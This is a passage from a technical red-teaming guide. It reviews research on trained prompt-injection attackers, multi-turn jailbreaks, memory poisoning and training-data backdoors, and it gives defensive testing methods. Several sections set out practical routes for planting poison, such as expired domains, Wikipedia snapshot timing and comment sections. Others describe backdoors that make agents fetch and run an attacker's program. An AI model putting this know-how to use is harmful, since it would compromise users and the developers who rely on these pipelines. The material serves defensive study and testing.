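An evolutionary search starts again for each target, while a trained attacker can reuse what it has learned. Training one against a strong model is difficult because it needs some early successes. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker with black-box access and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attacker writes K texts for the same scenario and learns by comparing the ones that worked with the ones that didn't. If each text succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting at least one of each is:

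1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If an attacker tries ten texts and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If each has a 0.1% chance, this falls to about 1%, and if no text ever works, the attacker learns nothing.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, solved this problem by training the attacker on a series of increasingly resistant models. They started with a small open model and used the *PISmith* method at each stage. They then tested the attacker on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection scenarios, and counted a scenario as broken if any of ten attempts worked:

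| Models used in training, in order | Broken on GPT-5.6 Luna | Broken on GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, then Luna | 1.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 nano, then the model under test | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o mini was too easy as a first training target. An attacker that had learned to beat it still failed almost every time against Luna, so it had few successes to learn from in the next stage.

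The final attacker also worked on unseen models. It broke 47.3% of the scenarios on GPT-6 Luna, 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 95.4% on a DeepSeek model, and 87.1% on a model with a defense designed to resist adaptive injections. A fixed attack scored 0% on five of the six unseen models and 3.6% on the sixth.

The training scenarios all involved GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the overall figures include the benchmark's GitHub scenarios. On GPT-6 Luna, the attacker broke 80% of the GitHub scenarios but only 15% of the shopping ones. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, the corresponding attackers broke 72.5% of scenarios on GPT-5.6 Luna and 29.9% on Terra. So the attacker learned something that carries over to other tasks, but the overall figures overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

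Reinforcement learning also produces strong jailbreaks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models to hold conversations of up to five turns and adjust to each reply. The best one succeeded about 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and between 82% and 93% of the time against three smaller models it had not trained against. Models whose refusals the researchers or others had merely removed were willing to attack but much less effective, succeeding between about 11% and 55% of the time against GPT-4.1.

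But the trained attackers came to rely on a few ways of framing their requests, which may explain why the defenders trained alongside them were weaker against other styles of attack. Attacks succeeded against the best defender only 4.7% of the time on one standard test, but 24% of the time on a collection of older jailbreaks in a different style. *AutoPI* argues that a test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a technique, however well it adapts the ones it includes. A red team should therefore combine a trained attacker with people and other automated methods.

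### How leading models fare

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to test and to improve its own models. During training, GPT-Red attacked a group of defender models that were learning to resist it, so both sides improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red then broke 84% of the scenarios in a test on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. This is the opposite of the 2025 result, in which the crowd beat the automated search, but the attackers, targets and scenarios were different.

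The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, its resistance may not carry over to a new attacker. The figure also covers only attacks that arrive through the chat. Failure rates are higher when attacks come through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained did far better against Luna and Terra, two other versions of GPT-5.6, with injections hidden in outside content.

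Attack success rates against Anthropic's models have fallen too. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Such figures can vary widely with the number of attempts and the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

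The same caution applies to low success rates per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss the deadline. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

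Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' test saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the paper describes its results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn. That is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could do better. GPT-Red later did much better than people in a copy of the same test.

Fixed jailbreak tricks have largely stopped working on the best models, but adaptive attacks have not. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models resisted most attacks and almost all fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks revised the request after each refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared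 with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring around the model.

### Attacks that wait, and limits on the damage

An agent with a memory can also store malicious text and act on it weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that planted false entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that continue from one session to another, so a red team has to build such tests itself, by planting text in one session and checking the agent's behavior in later ones.

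Evidence about defenses for agents is also patchy. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, including agents with backdoors. They found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 in which someone had tested the safeguard against that attack.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Models released since then resist it much better, but the results for trained attackers give agent owners good reason to plan for an injection that works. They can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve payments or deletions. Testers can check these limits without a successful injection. They can instruct a test copy of the agent to attempt the harmful action and see whether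 the software around it prevents the damage.

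## How corrupted training data changes a model

Someone who poisons training data never has to touch the model, because the developer's own training turns the bad examples into changed weights.

### What a model learns from a bad example

Suppose the toy spam filter from the first section keeps learning from messages that users report. A spammer opens some accounts, sends them messages containing "free", "pills" and a rare word that nobody else uses, and reports every message as legitimate. A common training rule changes the points for word i after each report:

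change in wᵢ = −α × (p − y) × xᵢ

Here p is the filter's estimated probability that the message is spam, and y is the reported label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. The value of xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a small step size. If p is 0.9, y is 0 and α is 0.1, each of the three words loses 0.09 points.

The points for "free" and "pills" soon recover, because ordinary spam also contains these words and other users label it correctly. More clean messages never change the points for the rare word, because xᵢ is 0 for that word in everyone else's messages. If its points end up at −3, adding the rare word to a message with "free" and "pills" lowers the message's score from 5 to 2, so the filter lets it through. The owner sees no drop in accuracy, since nobody else uses the word.

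The spammer didn't need to know the filter's weights, or even that it adds up points, because almost any algorithm that fits its training data well would learn to associate the rare word with legitimate mail. Someone who perturbs an input has to find a mistake the model already makes, which is easier if they know the model. A poisoner introduces the mistake through the training data, and the developer then trains it into whatever model they are using.

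Neural networks are less predictable than the toy filter because different inputs share the same weights, so clean data can partly overwrite what a network learned from poisoned data. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much of the poisoned data's effect remains.

### What the attacker must control

Researchers classify poisoning by its effect and by what the attacker has to control:

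| Kind | Effect after deployment | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The model gets worse for everyone | Training examples, often a large share of them |
| Targeted poisoning | The model gets a few chosen inputs wrong | Some training examples, but nothing after deployment |
| Backdoor | The model misbehaves when the trigger is present | Some training examples, and usually the later input as well |
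| Clean-label version of any of these | The same | The content of some examples, but not their labels |
| Model poisoning | Any of these | The weights, the updates to them or the training code |

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was availability poisoning. A simpler method is to add examples with wrong labels, which takes no knowledge of the model but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, may require a large percentage of the data. An attacker who knows the model and its data can instead calculate the most damaging examples, P:

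maximize over P the loss L(θ*, V), where θ* is what training on D + P produces

D is the clean training data, and V is a set of ordinary examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The calculation takes a lot of compute because every change to the poisoned data P changes the weights that training would produce. An attacker with partial knowledge can run the calculation on a surrogate model and hope that the poisoned examples also work on the target.

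Standard accuracy tests usually reveal availability poisoning because the damage is so widespread. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this damage grows in language models. They trained poisoned and clean models in matched pairs and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, where ε is the poisoned share of the data:

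increase ≈ C × εᵃ

Ordinary training ends near a point where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Standard theory therefore predicts that damage grows with the square of the amount of poison (a = 2), so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues found an exponent that was not a whole number and that changed with the model's size and stage of training. Testers who measure the damage at one level of poison should not rely on the standard theory to predict it at another.

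Targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who controls labels. In the earlier office door example, an intruder could add photographs of their own face, labeled with an employee's name, to the training data. They would then not need to alter their appearance to get through the door.

Attackers who supply training data often don't choose its labels. Security companies, for example, collect suspicious files from the public and label them with antivirus software. In a clean-label attack on an image classifier, the attacker might take a photograph of a dog and change it faintly until the network represents it much like a particular photograph of a cat. A person still correctly labels the altered photograph "dog". Training then teaches the network that images represented this way are dogs, so it may classify the cat photograph as a dog. The attacker needs a model to calculate the change, but a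 surrogate for the target model may be enough.

Backdoors became a major subject in 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained network gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. A clean-label backdoor, which leaves the labels correct, typically needs more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The network can learn correct labels from the objects in the pictures and ignore the patch.

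Model poisoning often targets federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send malicious changes. Most backdoors planted this way fade from the shared model if those devices stop taking part regularly.

Documented attacks on real systems have been much cruder than most of this research. Besides the abuse of Tay, Vassilev and colleagues list campaigns around 2016 in which spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many slightly different versions of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make it misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning after release, so the attackers could poison them just by using them.

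### Getting bad data into a web-scale dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Users download each image from its original site. But domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired name can put a different image at the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets for $60. In one of them, which lists about 400 million images, that would be about 40,000 images. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned,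 though their server returned only an error message.

The researchers then tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the 400-million-image dataset. They could not change the captions, so they chose image addresses whose captions already suited the attack. A model trained on this data gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

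Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia took on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot. It stays there even after volunteers undo it on the live page, which they often do within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

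The researchers searched two of the image datasets and found no sign that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose. After they warned the people who maintain the datasets, six datasets began to include a digital fingerprint of each image, so downloaders can reject any image that has changed. Rejecting changed images stops the attack but also discards many harmless ones. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, because websites often resize or recompress pictures.

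Public comment sections are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a malicious comment would reach the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl. When they substituted their own text for these comments in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the converted pages passed a developer's quality filters:

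0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13% of all pages

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, and an attacker who skipped those pages would have to try about 6,300. The real numbers may be higher, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites, and many sites block automated comments. The researchers also tested only one developer's filters.

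Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but that text never reaches the dataset because the crawler saves each page before the advertisements load.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner needs a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be hard to attack, because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data.

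The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and left its other text normal. An attacker could use this to stop a model from working on web pages that contain the trigger. The study did not show that 250 documents could make a model leak data, write insecure code or help with a crime. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes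 the behavior as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior.

Gibberish poison may also be easy to remove by accident, because some developers have an AI system rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted.

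In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, regardless of their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

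The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a harmful backdoor that made models comply with dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But fine-tuning data is harder to reach than the public web, because an attacker might have to infiltrate a contractor that writes it.

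### A backdoor that survived an agent's training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behavior and tracked it from pretraining to the finished agent. Their attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the model, the rest of its training or the format of its conversations. The target is a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing computer commands. When the trigger appears, the backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

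The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

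The experiments used two kinds of backdoor trigger. The rare trigger never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read, as in a prompt injection. The everyday trigger occurs naturally in file names at a particular organization, so a user there can set off the backdoor with an ordinary request.

The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts containing its trigger and ran every prompt 32 times. The table shows how often the agent wrote the malicious command, averaged over three training runs:

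| Model size (parameters) | Everyday trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Everyday trigger: per try | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger: per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That emphasis is reasonable for an attack on many users, but the per-try figure better reflects the risk of a single request. The rare trigger's successes were also concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, the backdoor would have fired at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts, rather than the 10.5% observed.

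Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the everyday trigger, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare trigger. A red team that trains only one poisoned model could therefore seriously misjudge the risk.

An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer contained the command. A separate AI model judged that at least 93% of a sample of these commands would have worked if someone had run them.

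How the poisoned documents expressed the rule mattered as much as the trigger. The table covers documents that state the rule as fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitate conversations with an agent were much less effective. On the largest model, their 32-try rate was 3.2% with the everyday trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned way of responding but does not correct a false belief. Whatever the reason, a filter that removes suspicious chat transcripts would miss the more dangerous documents.

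The backdoor was often hard to see before the clean training began. With the everyday trigger, the 32-try rate on the largest model averaged 30.2% after pretraining and was only 1.3% in one run. The average rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage, and later stages barely changed it. The researchers explain that the raw model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, and that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching it that format.

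Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After all the training, they got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. On 300 standard command-line prompts without a trigger, the finished agents never wrote the malicious command. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from their own test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

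The everyday trigger also worked on file names that were not in the poisoned documents. After the first clean stage, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on new names and 92.2% on names that were in those documents. The model had learned the general pattern, so a defender could not stop the attack by blocking a list of known names.

### Fixed counts and percentages

At first sight, the two studies disagree about whether an attacker needs a few hundred documents or a fixed share of the data:

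| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of poison | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |
| Share of the data | 0.00016% to 0.0035% in standard datasets | 0.1% |
| Planted behavior | Gibberish | A command that runs the attacker's program |
| When measured | At the end of pretraining | After three more stages of clean training |
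| Effect of model size | Little | Larger models more vulnerable |

Hu and colleagues trained all of their main models on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was also about the same number of poisoned documents every time. Those results therefore don't show whether the percentage or the number matters. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to vary the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did. Neither study found that larger models need more poison.

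The studies show that some backdoors need much more poisoned data than others. In a single run with the largest model and the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned data to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study, but the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. With 250 of the shorter documents, the backdoor did not activate in any of five tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

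Part of the difference must come from the behavior, since a model can produce gibberish in many ways but has to reproduce the attacker's command almost exactly. The clean training may also have weakened the backdoor. The two studies differ in both respects, so they can't show how much each contributes. An owner should not treat 250 documents or 0.1% as a general threshold for danger.

It is also unclear whether larger models are always more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with comments that favored one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, preference for that company rose by about 19 percentage points during pretraining in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

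Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. One possible reason is that the preference had no trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations might correct a general bias toward a company, but it has less chance to correct a response to text that never appears in those conversations. The model sizes also barely overlap, so neither trend is a safe guide to models hundreds of times larger.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

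*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data to a poisoned training set strengthens the poison's effect rather than diluting it.

Their simplest example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers put a small mark on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. They also included correctly labeled, unmarked images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training on this data, the network almost always read a marked 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as 7. But it made the same mistake on only 9.8% of marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

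The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labeled 0s to 4s without the mark, and the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data alone did not cause the increase. In the original data, every 0 to 4 had the mark, so the network could learn to predict the label 7 from either the shape of the digit or the mark. With the clean 0s to 4s added, the shape no longer reliably predicted that label, but the mark still did.

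The effect also occurs in language models. The researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait this way from a copy of itself, even when the training data has no visible connection to the trait, but here the fresh copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered the named user in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

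Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how strongly the trigger brings out the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match apart from the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent the model's tendency to stay as it was. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 250 poisoned examples and the same 100,000 matched ones, L is 0.14, so clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples.

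The formula reproduces the general pattern of the results, but it does not predict one experiment's finding that a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

The researchers found a smaller effect with harmful behavior. They trained a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that encouraged it. When later given that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

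These results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference. For every poisoned example, their fine-tuning data always included a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger, so it already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor also had plenty of contrast, because nearly all the other text in the dataset was normal and had no trigger.

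Nobody has yet shown the strengthening effect in pretraining or in very large models. The language-model experiments used two models, of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data, and it disappeared in the German experiment when general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists. Even so, a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch by itself could wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. The test model should also train on the clean data that the batch would join.

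## Testing a training pipeline or a supplied model for poisoning

A red team can't test for poisoning just by querying the finished model, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 300 billion years.

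Testers examine how data and models enter the owner's systems. They can send harmless marked records through each data route, poison an isolated copy of the model, and inspect any model from outside.

### Entry points in an agent's supply chain

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent in *Malice in Agentland*. In every test, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server.

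An attacker can pose as a data provider and supply poisoned traces. On simulated customer-service tasks, adding 100 poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones made the trained agent leak data 97.1% of the time. On web-browsing tasks, 454 poisoned samples, about 1% of the data, produced a leak rate of 99.1%.

An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. After Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and 100% of the time on web tasks. They had used far more poisoned data than they needed to plant these backdoors, so backdoors planted with less might not survive fine-tuning as well.

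Attackers can poison training data without access to the dataset. Developers may let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites and use tools, then train a cheaper agent on its traces. If an attacker hides a prompt injection in a page or tool and the teacher obeys it, the harmful action becomes a training example. Training on data with only 5% such examples raised the rate at which a customer-service agent obeyed the injection from 17% to 100%. For a web agent, training on data with 2.3% such examples raised the rate from 41% to 91.7%.

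*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post by Microsoft's red team and security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Sending marked records through each route

Testers first list every route into the training data, such as web pages, purchased datasets, contractors' work, user feedback and agent traces. For each route, they write harmless records containing a unique random code. They submit the records as an outsider would, search for the codes after each stage of processing, and delete the records before real training begins. On the public web, they should use only pages they own.

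Some records should also contain a harmless made-up fact, because a fact is more likely than a code to survive rewriting by an AI system. To test trace collection, the team can put a harmless instruction for the teacher agent on a test page, then count how many of the resulting traces the developer keeps.

The counts show how hard an attacker would have to work:

records to submit = poisoned records needed ÷ share that reaches training

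If 20 of 1,000 marked records reach training, an attacker who needs 100 to get through must submit about 5,000. A count of zero doesn't prove that an attacker can't use the route. If 3% of records get through on average, a test batch of 100 has about a 5% chance of getting none through, but an attacker who submits 10,000 will get about 300 through.

The records should imitate several kinds of poison, because a filter may catch one kind and miss another. Boisvert and colleagues screened their data with four AI models built to flag harmful content. One caught 69.3% of the web traces that contained a prompt injection, but only 3.2% of those in which the attacker had added a harmful action. Even the higher rate would have left about 380 of 1,242 poisoned traces, and 225 were enough for the backdoor to start working in the direct-poisoning test. Another filter flagged 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service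 traces and 51.8% of the clean ones, because legitimate requests often contained addresses and card numbers.

Data can pass screening and still do harm, so testers also need to measure what the surviving records would do to a model.

### Poisoning an isolated copy at several doses

To test a training pipeline, testers copy it into an isolated environment. They plant a backdoor with a harmless effect, such as printing a fixed message, and retrain the model with different numbers of poisoned examples. They then plot how often the backdoor works, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, against the number of poisoned examples.

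The table below shows what the test should produce. Its numbers are invented for illustration. They assume 10,000 training examples in total and five training runs at each dose, with the range across runs in parentheses:

| Poisoned examples | Backdoor success, familiar tasks | Backdoor success, new tasks | Backdoor fires without trigger | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% (80–82%) |
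| 50 | 1% (0–3%) | 0% | 0% | 81% (80–82%) |
| 100 | 38% (5–80%) | 6% (0–15%) | 0% | 81% (79–82%) |
| 200 | 94% (88–98%) | 41% (20–65%) | 0.1% (0–0.3%) | 80% (79–82%) |
| 400 | 99% (98–100%) | 87% (80–93%) | 0.2% (0–0.5%) | 80% (79–81%) |

In this example, the owner could not detect the backdoor by monitoring accuracy. If 2% of submitted records reach training, an attacker would need to submit about 10,000 records to plant 200, the number that reliably works on familiar tasks.

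The poison doses tested should be close together, because the backdoor's success rate can rise abruptly. In the customer-service tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked 1.0% of the time with 80, and 97.1% with 100. A team that stopped at 80 would have concluded that the pipeline was almost immune.

Testers should also try more than one trigger. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

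The column for new tasks matters because a backdoor may work only in situations that resemble its training data. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft, planted backdoors in two small coding models. When about 600 poisoned examples were added to about 2,400 solved programming tasks, the backdoors worked 86% to 100% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 33% to 63% of the time in unfamiliar code repositories. Doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the success rate in unfamiliar repositories to 84% to 95%. One backdoor was also tested with only about 240 poisoned examples in the training data, and it never worked in those repositories.

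These doses are much higher than those in *Malice in Agentland*. The studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so an owner can't infer a safe threshold from either one. The pretraining studies don't establish a safe threshold either.

The unpoisoned copy must go through the same retraining as the others. In Syros and colleagues' study, the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning. But they cite other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five percentage points, so the poison may not explain the whole drop.

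Testers should repeat their measurements after every later stage of training. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised the smaller model's score to 35.6%, while its backdoor success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues report that this training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model that is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out. Its overall score on a harder coding test fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after poisoning and was still 47.3% after the extra training.

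### Checking where a model came from

An owner who receives a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. Testers should ask the supplier which base model it used, how it changed that model and what audits it ran. They should also check the file's cryptographic signature, which can show who signed the model and whether anyone has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the supplier signed it.

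If the original base model is available, testers can compare its weights with those of the model under test. This can reveal backdoors planted without any poisoned training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, demonstrates one such method, Lazarus, which edits a few neurons directly.

A neuron in the model's last layer changes the scores of possible next tokens, and the size of the change depends on the neuron's activation. Some neurons are dormant, contributing almost nothing on ordinary inputs. Lazarus rewrites a dormant neuron so that it activates only after the trigger and greatly raises the score of one token in the attacker's command. A chain of about seven such neurons can produce a seven-token command, which is long enough to download and run a program.

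Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model using 23 examples. The model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test records containing the trigger. On a 27-billion-parameter model, 23 examples gave a 51.0% success rate and about 2,400 gave 83.7%. The tests used recorded conversations, so they don't show how often a triggered agent would carry out the attack when acting freely. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

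Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, so comparing the model with its base model can expose it. A backdoor learned during fine-tuning is harder to find this way because its effects are mixed with the legitimate changes. If the base model was already poisoned, the comparison won't reveal that poisoning.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model to flag suspicious activity. It caught every attack, but wrongly flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The monitor's examples of normal activity did not match those tasks closely enough.

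### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does. The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

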